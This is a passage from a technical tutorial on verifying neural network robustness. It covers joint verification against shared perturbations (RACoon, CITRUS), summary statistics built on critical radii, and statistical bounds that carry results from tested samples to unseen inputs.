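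On the line, the margins are linear in the shift δ. The input 0.45 has a margin of 0.05 − δ in favour of class A, and the input 0.6 has a margin of 0.1 + δ in favour of class B. At r = 0.12, their separate minimums are −0.07 and −0.02, so each input can be misclassified when its shift is chosen separately. The linear program minimises the larger of the two margins. The minimum is at δ = −0.025, where both margins equal 0.075. Because this is above zero, no single shift misclassifies both inputs. The proof would still hold with the imprecise verifier from the earlier example, whose bounds were 0.03 too low, because t would be 0.045.

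There is another way to find the same number, and it shows why the two inputs help each other. A weighted average of the two bounds is never above the larger one. With non-negative weights λ₁ and λ₂ that add up to 1, the smallest value of the average over all permitted δ is:

G = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ − r · (sum over all pixels of |λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂|)

The best weights make G equal to the smallest t. Putting all the weight on one input gives the same result as checking that input separately, which is −0.07 or −0.02 in the example. Equal weights cancel the slopes −1 and 1, leaving 0.075, the average of 0.05 and 0.1, at any radius. Joint analysis therefore gains most when a change that hurts one input helps the other, and gains nothing when both inputs have the same slopes.

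### Tuning the bounds together

In a real network, the slopes depend on choices that the verifier makes at each undecided ReLU unit. If s is the unit's input, the line αs is a valid lower bound on its output for any α from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each input separately and only then bring in the shared δ. The best α for one input alone may be a poor choice for the pair.

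For example, let δ run from −1 to 1, and let two inputs have these margins:

margin 1 = ReLU(0.5 + δ) − 0.2,  margin 2 = 0.2 − δ

Input 1 fails only when δ is below −0.3, and input 2 only when δ is above 0.2, so no δ breaks both. When input 1 is checked separately, the bound α(0.5 + δ) − 0.2 has its highest minimum, −0.2, at α = 0. The bound is then −0.2 for every δ, and the linear program fails at δ = 1. Setting α = 1 is the worst choice for input 1 alone, because the minimum drops to −0.7, but it is the best choice for the pair. The bound becomes 0.3 + δ, and the larger of 0.3 + δ and 0.2 − δ is never below 0.25, so the proof succeeds.

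Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, jointly tunes the α values of several inputs and the weights λ, using gradient steps that raise G. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a proof is correct even if the search doesn't find the best values. On one MNIST network, tuning each image in a pair separately gave a bound of −0.2. Putting the separately tuned bounds into the linear program raised it to −0.05, which was still too low for a proof, while joint tuning raised it above zero, which was enough.

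For larger groups, RACoon has to choose which inputs to tune together, since twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. It works in four steps:

1. It runs an ordinary single-input verifier and sets aside the inputs that it proves robust, because no shared perturbation can break them.
2. From the rest, it picks up to about ten inputs that came closest to a proof.
3. It tunes the bounds jointly for small subsets of these.
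4. It asks an optimisation solver for the smallest number of inputs that the bounds leave correct under any one δ.

The last step needs variables that are 0 or 1, as in the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues. The number of these variables grows with the number of inputs and classes instead of the number of units in the network. Zeng and colleagues introduced this arrangement, which makes the calculation practical for groups of inputs.

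### How much the joint analysis gains

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on fourteen combinations of network and radius, comparing it with Zeng and colleagues' method and with checking each input separately. They used 20 random images at a time for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the proved worst-case accuracy for six of the combinations. IBP, COLT and DiffAI are ways of training networks for provable robustness.

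| Network | Training | L-infinity radius | Separate checks | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | PGD | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
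| CIFAR-10, IBPMedium | IBP | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

Across all fourteen combinations, RACoon's figure was 3 to 22 percentage points higher than that of Zeng and colleagues' method, and 6 to 25 points higher than the figure from checking each input separately. RACoon took less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and less than 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 100 images per network.

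Some of the gain over separate checks comes from tuning the bounds, not from sharing the perturbation. The separate checks in the table used fixed bounds, and tuning α for each input alone would have improved them. Banerjee and Singh report that Zeng and colleagues' method beat checks tuned this way on the two networks with standard training, which implies that it had no advantage on the others. A complete verifier would be an even stronger baseline, since it could verify every input that is robust on its own.

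Another test measured how many characters a network can misread in a string of 20 binary digits when the same distortion affects the whole string. For an MNIST network with IBP training at radius 0.30, the average upper limit was 12 errors when each digit was checked separately, 11 with Zeng and colleagues' method, and 3 with RACoon. For someone who reads account numbers or postcodes from images, a limit on errors across the whole string may be more useful than separate results for each digit.

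The proved accuracies are lower bounds, and attacks show how far below the truth they can be. Zeng and colleagues compared their own bounds with three attacks that search for a shared perturbation. For a network with ordinary training at radius 16/255, they proved a worst-case accuracy of only 0.33%, but no attack pushed the accuracy below 98.6%. The same network with IBP training had a proved figure of 95.66%, close to the 98.59% that it kept under the strongest attack. (Zeng and colleagues label these as CIFAR-10 results, although accuracies near 99% look more like MNIST.)

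At radius 80/255, the proved figure was zero for both the ordinary network and one with PGD training. Yet one attack reduced the ordinary network to 26.46%, while the PGD-trained network kept at least 95.13% under all three attacks. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the proved figure to compare networks and defences, but these results support that only where the bounds are fairly tight, as they are after IBP training. Elsewhere, a low figure may be due more to the verifier than to the network.

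RACoon can also fail to prove a true claim, and Banerjee and Singh state that it doesn't scale to networks for datasets such as ImageNet. They suggested combining it with branch and bound. Later work has taken this approach, including the tool RABBit and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

### From batches to a whole dataset

A joint calculation over 10,000 test images would be far too large, but an analyst can divide the dataset into batches and add up the results. For any one δ, the number of correct answers in the dataset is the sum of the numbers in the batches. Each of those is at least as high as the worst case for its batch, so:

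worst case for the dataset ≥ (worst case for batch 1) + (worst case for batch 2) + … + (worst case for the last batch)

Under any perturbation δ, including the one that is worst for the whole dataset, each batch's accuracy is at least its own worst-case accuracy. The average of the batches' worst-case accuracies, weighted by batch size, is therefore a lower bound on the dataset's worst-case accuracy. This bound can be too low because it lets each batch have a different worst perturbation, while the real threat applies the same one to every input. The bound is still valid if lower bounds from an incomplete verifier replace the exact batch results.

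The choice of batches affects how good the bound is. These are two ways to pair the six inputs at r = 0.12:

| Pairs | Correct in the worst case, per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.6; 0.1 and 0.3; 0.8 and 0.95 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.3 and 0.45; 0.6 and 0.8; 0.1 and 0.95 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 of 6 |

The true worst case is five. Pairing 0.45 with 0.6 finds it, because the two inputs fail under opposite shifts and no single shift can make both fail. The other grouping puts them in separate batches, so each batch loses one input to a different shift, and the result is no better than checking each input separately. Since every grouping gives a valid lower bound, an analyst can try several and keep the highest. Merging two batches never lowers the exact bound, but it makes the calculation harder. Grouping inputs with opposite weaknesses is almost the reverse of BaVerLy's approach, which saves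 time by grouping inputs on which the network behaves alike.

### Extending the result to new inputs

A shared perturbation is usually a threat to inputs that nobody has collected yet. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove a statistical result. They draw n labelled inputs at random and compute the proved worst-case accuracy v for the whole sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw, every perturbation within the radius leaves the network with an accuracy of at least v − t on new inputs from the same source. The allowance t is the solution of:

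(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ)

For 90% confidence, ξ is 0.1, and the allowance is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 inputs and 3.5 for 1,000. The paper's example tests an MNIST network at radius 6/255. A sample of 1,000 images gave a guarantee of 84.73%, which corresponds to a proved accuracy of about 88.2% on the sample.

The allowance is the same as for estimating the accuracy under a single fixed perturbation, even though there are infinitely many possible perturbations. This is because the proof uses only the perturbation δ that is worst for the whole source of inputs. Since δ doesn't depend on the sample, an ordinary bound for the average of independent yes-or-no results applies. The sample may have a different worst perturbation, but that can only lower v and make the guarantee more conservative.

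The same reasoning applies to batch averages, because the average of the batches' worst-case accuracies is no higher than the worst-case accuracy for all the batches together. RACoon's 85.5% for the COLT network came from ten batches of 20 images. The allowance for 200 images is about 8 points. If the draws were independent, the network would therefore keep at least 77.5% accuracy on new MNIST images under any one perturbation of radius 0.15, with 90% confidence.

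The guarantee assumes that the sampled inputs were drawn independently from the same source as the future inputs, and that the network was fixed before they were drawn. The sample also has to include inputs the network misclassifies. A reference set leaves those out, so a figure computed on it would apply only to future inputs that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation.

### Training against shared perturbations

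Standard robust training looks for the worst perturbation of each training input and lowers the average of the resulting errors. If the threat is a shared perturbation, training should instead lower the highest average error that any one perturbation can cause. This error is never higher than the average of the separate worst cases, because a shared perturbation can't cause more error on an input than that input's own worst perturbation. Xu and Singh argue that standard robust training therefore constrains the network more than this threat requires, which lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

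The training method CITRUS aims to penalise only perturbations that make the network misclassify at least two inputs. Finding all of these would take too much computation, so it uses an approximation. For each input in a training batch, it searches for the perturbation that causes the highest error and adds it to all the other inputs in the batch. It then computes guaranteed bounds on the network's scores over a small box around each resulting point, and training adjusts the network to improve those bounds.

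In a batch of just 0.45 and 0.6 at r = 0.12, the worst shift for 0.45 is upwards, which moves 0.6 deeper into class B. The worst shift for 0.6 is downwards, which moves 0.45 deeper into class A. CITRUS therefore finds no serious fault in the classifier, while standard robust training would penalise both inputs and could never make the classifier robust at both. The approximation is imperfect, though. If 0.3 were added to the batch, its worst shift would also be upwards, and CITRUS would penalise 0.45 for a shift that causes no other input to be misclassified.

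On datasets including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Xu and Singh report that networks trained with CITRUS were up to 10.3% more accurate on unperturbed inputs than networks trained with earlier methods for provable robustness. In a comparison with training on shared perturbations found by attacks, the proved worst-case accuracy was 35.62% for CITRUS and 1.51% for the attack-based alternative. Part of that gap is probably because CITRUS networks are easier to verify, since CITRUS trains on the kind of bounds that verifiers use and attack-based training does not. CITRUS training does not guarantee robustness, because it covers only small boxes around selected points, so the finished network still needs a verifier. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) continues the research on training against shared perturbations.

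## Summarising many verdicts in a figure for the network

A run over thousands of inputs produces thousands of verdicts, and people who compare networks usually want a single number. They can calculate several, each of which supports a different claim. The common ones all follow from the inputs' critical radii. An input's critical radius is the largest radius at which it is still locally robust, so on the line from 0 to 1 it is the distance to the boundary at 0.5. (For 0.45 it is strictly a limit, because the neighbourhood of radius 0.05 already touches class B.)

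| Summary | Value for the six inputs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at r = 0.08 | 5 of 6, or 83% | Five of these inputs have no fault within 0.08 |
| Smallest critical radius | 0.05 | None of these inputs has a fault closer than 0.05 |
| Mean critical radius | 0.25 | The nearest fault is 0.25 away on average |
| Distribution of critical radii | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 | The share of robust inputs is known at every radius |

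An analyst can get the other three summaries from the distribution by plotting the share of inputs still robust at each radius. The curve's height at 0.08 is the robust accuracy at that radius. The curve first drops below 100% at the smallest critical radius, and the area under it equals the mean critical radius.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is usually known only to within a range. If a verifier proves p of n inputs robust, and the network misclassifies m inputs or an attack finds a fault near them, then:

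p/n ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − m/n

Of the six inputs, four have proofs and one has a known fault from the earlier tests, so the robust accuracy is between 67% and 83%. Each input's critical radius lies between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a known fault. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over all inputs gives bounds on the mean critical radius, and taking the minimum of each set gives bounds on the smallest critical radius.

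The lower bound depends on the verifier as well as the network. Maleki and colleagues explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that a network trained with one kind of bound may score poorly when the verifier uses another. A network's rank by proved share therefore depends partly on how well it suits the verifier. One network is certain to be more robust than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. A network with a range of 60% to 75% is more robust than one with 50% to 58%, but not necessarily more robust than one with 55% to 70%.

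The choice of denominator matters too. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, note that some studies count all inputs, while others leave out those that the network misclassifies. The two figures are related by:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × share of correctly classified inputs that are robust

Leaving out the misclassified inputs can make a worse classifier look better. If the boundary in the example moves from 0.5 to 0.44, the classifier now misclassifies the input 0.45, and the reference set shrinks from six inputs to five. All five are robust at r = 0.08, so the share of robust inputs rises from 83% to 100%. The smallest critical radius rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and the mean from 0.25 to 0.30. The robust accuracy at r = 0.08, which counts all six inputs, stays at 83%. One remedy is to give every misclassified input a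 critical radius of zero.

### The smallest critical radius

The smallest critical radius gives a guarantee for every input in the reference set, because the joint robustness claim holds at every radius below it. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) estimated this radius for a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. The network has 20 hidden units and uses five genes, which a standard selection method picked from 7,129 genetic attributes. It correctly classified all 38 training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

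Naseer and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach. For each correctly classified test sample, they started with a wide range of noise and narrowed it until the program could show that no noise in the range changed the sample's class. Noise of up to 11% in either direction changed no sample's class. Some samples kept their class with noise of up to 50%, so the 11% figure describes the most fragile sample rather than a typical one.

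The noise is relative to each reading, so a gene with a reading of 200 can change by 22, and one with a reading of 20 by only 2.2. The neighbourhoods therefore have different sizes and shapes for different patients. The analysis also assumes that noise comes in whole percentages, which gives 23 settings per gene from −11% to 11%, or about 6.4 million combinations for five genes. It could miss a fault that occurs only at a fractional percentage, such as 7.5%.

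Apart from this gap, the small size of the test set is a problem only when Naseer and colleagues describe 11% as the noise tolerance of the network, rather than of those 32 samples. Testing more samples can lower the minimum but never raise it. If another 32 correctly classified samples came from the same source, there would be an even chance, ignoring ties, that the most fragile of all 64 was among the new ones.

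Naseer and colleagues also concluded that unbalanced training data had biased the network, because samples of one class were more likely to change class under noise and about 70% of the training samples belonged to the other class. But only a few samples were highly sensitive to noise, so the comparison between the classes depends on a few patients. The more fragile class might instead lie closer to the boundary for biological reasons, in which case a network trained on equal numbers could show the same pattern. Naseer and colleagues did not retrain the network on balanced data to find out.

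Their other conclusion was about the sensitivity of each input. None of the faults they found involved an increase in the fifth input, and more involved an increase in the second input than a decrease. They suggest that laboratories could save their most expensive measurements for the sensitive genes. This is the least secure of the three results, because they did not try to find every fault, and the pattern may partly reflect the program's search order. They could have tested it directly by using the model checker to try to prove that no fault involves an increase in the fifth input.

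### The mean critical radius

The mean uses every input, so one fragile input affects it much less. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) define a network's global robustness as the expected critical radius over a test set. The average covers only the inputs in that set, so this is not global robustness in the usual sense. They measure distance with the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of the size of each change.

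Their method calculates bounds for many images at once:

1. For every image and every pixel, it tries a grid of values for that pixel and records the largest drop in the score of the image's class.
2. If no single-pixel change alters the class, the image's lower bound rises to 1. If one does, the critical radius is 0 and the image is finished.
3. For an upper bound, it applies the most damaging changes one after another until the class changes, and then undoes any that were unnecessary. The number of pixels still changed is the upper bound.
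4. It repeats the process with pairs of pixels, then with groups of three, and so on.

After each round, the true mean lies between the average lower and upper bounds, and Ruan and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate. They prove that the bounds eventually meet, but this can take far too long because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three.

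They therefore ran three rounds only on a network for MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Over 5,300 images, the estimate was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 after the third. The first round took less than a tenth of a second per image and came within 7% of the final figure. For one difficult image, the upper bound started at 27 pixels, and the second round cut the uncertainty from 26 pixels to 1. On a larger network for full-size images, they ran two rounds on 2,400 images and got close bounds for most of them.

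The guarantee depends on the grid, because a fault may occur only at pixel values between grid points. Ruan and colleagues limit the resulting error with a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change. A strict proof therefore needs a valid constant and a grid fine enough for that constant.

Even an exact mean doesn't show how the radii are spread. A mean of 2.1 pixels could come from a network that tolerates two changed pixels on nearly every image, or from one that tolerates three on 70% of images and none on the other 30%. An attacker who can change one pixel would find almost no faults in the first network, but would find them for 30% of the images in the second.

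### Finding the whole distribution

Bosman and colleagues argue for reporting the distribution of critical radii instead of robust accuracy at one radius. An expert may not know in advance which radius matters. Robust accuracy at one radius also doesn't show how much change each input tolerates. Two networks may have the same share of robust inputs at that radius, even if most inputs barely pass in one network and pass easily in the other.

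Bosman and colleagues looked for each critical radius among 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, measured in L-infinity. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a fault rules out every larger one, so a search can start in the middle and halve the range with each check. This takes at most eight checks if all of them finish. A check that runs out of time doesn't narrow the range, so they ran two checks at once, at radii that divide the range into thirds. If the program finds a proof at the larger radius or a fault at the smaller one, it cancels the other check. This reduced the average wait per training image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, although it used about a quarter more computing time.

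The search records the largest radius with a proof. If it finds a proof at 0.003 and a fault at 0.005, it records 0.003. Unfinished checks widened the gap between the two radii for only 61 of the 2,301 network-image pairs.

The main experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way. For each network, Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. The table gives the results for five of the networks.

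| Network | Test accuracy | Smallest radius, training | Smallest radius, test | Mean radius, training | Mean radius, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.027 |

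The smallest radius is a very unstable way to rank these networks. On the training images, net_256x4 tied for the lowest value among the 12 networks, but on the test images it had the highest. The means were much steadier, and no network's mean differed by more than 0.007 between the two sets.

The smallest radius and the mean can also lead to different conclusions about a change in training. When Bosman and colleagues retrained the nn design on images altered by a single-step attack, its mean radius on the training images rose from 0.030 to 0.188, but its smallest radius stayed at 0.001. The retrained network is far more robust around most images but still has a fault very close to at least one of them.

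### Two networks whose order reverses

Which of two networks appears more robust can depend on the radius used to compare them. In the example, this happens between the classifier with its boundary at 0.5 and one with its boundary moved only to 0.525. Both classifiers get all six inputs right.

| | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 0.525 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 (label A) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.425, 0.225, 0.075 |
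| Critical radii of 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 (label B) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 | 0.075, 0.275, 0.425 |
| Robust at r = 0.06 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Robust at r = 0.08 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Robust at r = 0.21 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Smallest critical radius | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Mean critical radius | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The boundary at 0.525 is better at r = 0.06, worse at 0.08 and better again at 0.21. Moving the boundary adds 0.025 to three radii and subtracts 0.025 from the other three, so the mean radius stays the same. Neither classifier is more robust at every r, so the choice between them depends on how large a perturbation is likely to be.

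For some pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the ranking depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.012, which many earlier studies used, the share of correctly classified training images around which the network was robust was 100% for net and 93% for relu_4_1024. At 0.04, the shares were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. The curves of relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 also cross, at a radius between 0.06 and 0.08. But relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at every radius, so the choice of radius doesn't affect the ranking of those two.

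Different networks also tend to be fragile around different images. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical radius for each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images. Between net and relu_4_1024 it was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively. If some inputs matter more than others, an analyst should look at their radii separately, because a network with a better overall distribution may be worse on those inputs.

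### What a failed test of difference leaves open

If critical radii followed a known mathematical curve, a small sample would be enough to estimate the robust accuracy at any radius. Bosman and colleagues tested whether they follow a log-normal distribution, which has a peak at fairly small values and a long tail of large ones. The logarithms of the values in such a distribution follow a bell curve. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The test rejects the fit if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

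The test rejected the log-normal fit for net_256x4 but not for the other 11 networks. This doesn't show that those 11 distributions are log-normal. With about 97 images, the test at its usual threshold rejects a fit only if the observed and fitted shares of robust inputs differ by more than about 14 percentage points at some radius. If the true share differed from the fitted one by ten points, the test would probably not detect it. With 400 images, the threshold falls to about 7 points. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 further training images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the fit. They attribute this to the test's behaviour on large samples of rounded values. Rounding the radii to steps of 0.002 probably contributes, but one would also expect this result if the log-normal curve were only a good approximation.

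An approximation may be good overall but still fail for the most fragile inputs. The radii of net_256x6 on the training images had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.003. Yet the smallest recorded radius among the 97 training images was 0.001, so that image has a fault within 0.003 unless an unfinished check made the recorded radius too low. Such an image has little effect on the test, because one image in 97 moves the cumulative curve by only about one percentage point.

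The same caution applies to the comparison between training and test images. The test found no significant difference for any of the 12 networks, and Bosman and colleagues suggest that the distribution on training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. But with about 97 images in each set, the two curves could be nearly 20 points apart at some radius without the difference being significant. Ten of the networks had a lower mean on the test images, and the other two had the same mean on both sets. These ten results are not independent, because every network was tested on the same 200 images, and the 100 test images may just have been harder. Still, they suggest a small difference that the test was too weak to detect. To support a claim that two distributions are practically the same, an analyst should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the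 data rule out anything larger.

On harder problems, even the distribution for the tested images is uncertain. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained in three ways, and got no result at any radius for between 30% and 62% of the test images. On two fully connected networks for German traffic signs, also trained in three ways, they got some result for every test image. But for 25% to 85% of the images, depending on the network and its training, at least one check between the last proof and the first fault gave no result. The average gap was as large as 0.029, or about seven of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. In such cases, a plot should show one curve for the proofs and another for the faults, with the true distribution somewhere between them.

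### Separate figures for each class

All four summaries combine the classes, so they can hide a class that is much more fragile than the rest. Suppose a test set has 900 inputs of a common class and 100 of a rare one. If the network is robust around every common input and half of the rare ones, its robust accuracy is 95% overall but only 50% for the rare class. The distribution over all inputs doesn't reveal this difference either, because it records how many inputs have a small critical radius but not which class they belong to. Averaging the two classes' robust accuracies gives 75%, which at least indicates a problem.

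In the running example, with r = 0.08 and the boundary at 0.5, the robust share is two of three for label A and three of three for label B. With the boundary at 0.525, it is two of three for both labels. The shares are equal at this radius only because label B's is lower than before, so equal shares are not always an improvement.

A breakdown by class would also have made the claim of bias in *FANNet* easier to judge, by showing how many samples of each type of leukaemia the network classified correctly and how much noise each one tolerated. The confusion matrix behind Downing and Bultan's fault coverage usefully complements such a breakdown.

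Separate figures for each class need more data. A hundred MNIST images contain only about ten of each digit, so one fragile image changes the figure for its digit by about ten percentage points. A low figure may also have little to do with training. If the inputs of one class lie closer to another class, as 0.45 does on the line, even the best possible boundary will leave them with smaller critical radii.

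## From the inputs tested to inputs not tested

A robust accuracy of 83% on six inputs describes only those six inputs. People usually want to know how often the network will be robust around the untested inputs it receives in use. A random sample can support an estimate of this, much as a poll of 1,000 voters supports a claim about an electorate, but only under conditions that robustness studies often fail to meet.

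### The premises and the bounds

The inputs that the claim is about are called the population. They might be all the digits that a post office will scan next year. The inference has three premises:

1. The tested inputs are independent random draws from the population.
2. The analyst fixed the network and the radius before seeing the inputs.
3. Every verdict is correct.

If these assumptions hold, the robust share of the population is probably close to the robust share of the sample. For a fixed network and radius, each input in the population either counts as robust (correctly classified, with no fault within that radius) or doesn't. If robust inputs make up a share q of the population, each draw is robust with probability q, like the toss of a biased coin. This is true whatever the size of the network or the number of pixels.

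Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share q̂ among n draws is far from q:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

t = √(ln 40 / (2n))

The half-width is 13.6 percentage points for 100 inputs, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every q, so its interval is wider than necessary when q is close to 0 or 1. The exact binomial interval is calculated from the probability of each possible count. If 95 of 100 inputs are robust, Hoeffding's interval runs from 81.4% to 100%, and the exact one from 88.7% to 98.4%. The difference is largest when no input fails. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If none of 1,000 inputs fails, the failure rate is therefore below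 about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound gives a limit of 3.9%.

Five of the six inputs on the line are robust at r = 0.08, which gives an exact interval from 36% to 99.6%. Even a perfect result on a large sample can't establish the joint claim for the whole population. A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million inputs.

### Wrong and missing verdicts

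Testing more inputs doesn't correct wrong verdicts on individual inputs. For one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, the failure rate at radius 0.4 was 39.22% when measured with PGD, but the exact rate on the same images was 48.98%. With 10,000 test images, a 95% interval around the PGD figure would end at 40.6%, well below the exact rate. An attack gives only an upper bound on the share of inputs that are robust, and proofs give only a lower bound (provided the verifier has no bugs).

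When proofs and attacks give only a lower and an upper bound on the share of sampled inputs that are robust, the range for the population can be estimated by widening each bound by the sampling error. For the wide CIFAR-10 network in the competition organisers' runs, between 60.28% and 74.61% of 10,000 test images were robust. Allowing 1.4 points at each end gives a range of 58.9% to 76.0% for the population. Most of this uncertainty comes from unfinished checks, so more computing time per image would help more than extra images.

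### Choosing after seeing the results

If an analyst checks ten networks on the same 1,000 inputs and reports the best score, that score is probably too high, because chance is likely to have contributed to it. To allow for K candidates, the analyst can replace ln 40 with ln(40K) in the formula for t. For ten networks and 1,000 inputs, the half-width grows from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the network using one set of inputs and report its score on a fresh set.

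The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same half-width as Hoeffding's, but for the whole curve of robust share against radius at once. An analyst who knows the critical radii of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs can therefore choose any radius after testing and still estimate the robust share there to within 4.3 percentage points.

### Training inputs

Training inputs violate two premises. Because the network's parameters depend on them, the network was not fixed beforehand, and the inputs are not random draws relative to the finished network. Suppose the six inputs on the line are the training set, and training puts the boundary at 0.525, in the gap between 0.45 and 0.6. All six are then robust at r = 0.07. But if new inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, 14% of them will lie within 0.07 of the boundary, so the true robust share is at most 86%.

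The size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for 12 ordinary MNIST networks, although their test could have missed a moderate one. The results are different for adversarial training, which lowers the network's error on attacked versions of the training inputs.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that, after a certain point, further training continued to reduce this error on the training images but increased it on the test images. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives the share of test images that the network misclassified under a PGD attack, both at its lowest during training and at the end of training.

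| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Lowest test error during training | Test error at the end | Increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) note in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that overfitted, adversarially trained networks can reach almost zero error on attacked training inputs. An analyst who tested such a network only on its training set would conclude that it was almost perfectly robust, even though it might fail on half of all new images.

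The training radius may explain why ordinary networks show so little of this. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports training one CIFAR-10 design at L-infinity radii from 0, which is ordinary training, to 10 (presumably in units of 1/255), and attacking each network at its own training radius. Robust overfitting was absent at small radii and dominant at large ones.

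There is also a theoretical reason to expect a larger gap. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, when neither the network nor the attacker can do better by changing alone, adversarial training overfits at least as much as ordinary training would on the attacked data. The extra overfitting arises because the network adapts to the perturbations it met in training, and an attacker can choose different ones later. Shi and colleagues prove that large networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new inputs, if the classes are well separated and the data and radius meet certain conditions. They still conclude that some gap is inevitable.

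Claims about unseen inputs must be tested on inputs that played no part in training. Even a test set loses some of its value if researchers use it to decide when to stop training. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopping when the error on those was lowest. The resulting network had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than if they had used the test set to choose when to stop.

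### Which population the sample represents

A result for a reference set applies only to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Multiplying that result by the network's accuracy gives the robust share of all inputs, but each factor has its own sampling error. It is simpler to draw from all inputs and count the misclassified ones as failures.

The draws must also be independent. A thousand video frames from ten car journeys contain much less information than a thousand frames each from a different journey, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The first 100 images in a file are a random sample only if the file is in random order.

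A test set may also come from a narrower population than its name suggests. Mu and Lim remark in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) that MNIST is an unbiased sample only of digits written by American employees and high school students. A result on its test set doesn't directly apply to digits written elsewhere.

If the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in the test set, the analyst can reweight the results. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects this with the operational profile, a term from software engineering for how often each kind of input occurs in use. The analyst divides the inputs into kinds, estimates the robust share sⱼ of each, and weights it by its expected frequency wⱼ:

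robust share in use = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

On the line, suppose the true boundary is at 0.5 and the classifier has learned it exactly. If inputs are spread evenly, 84% are robust at r = 0.08. All the failures lie between 0.42 and 0.58, so 20% of the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are robust, and all the inputs outside that range are. If half of the inputs in use fall between 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60% of the inputs in use are robust.

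Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies more on the kinds of input that were rare in the test set. A thousand evenly spread test inputs would include about 200 between 0.4 and 0.6, and reweighting would increase the half-width from 4.3 points to 5.4.

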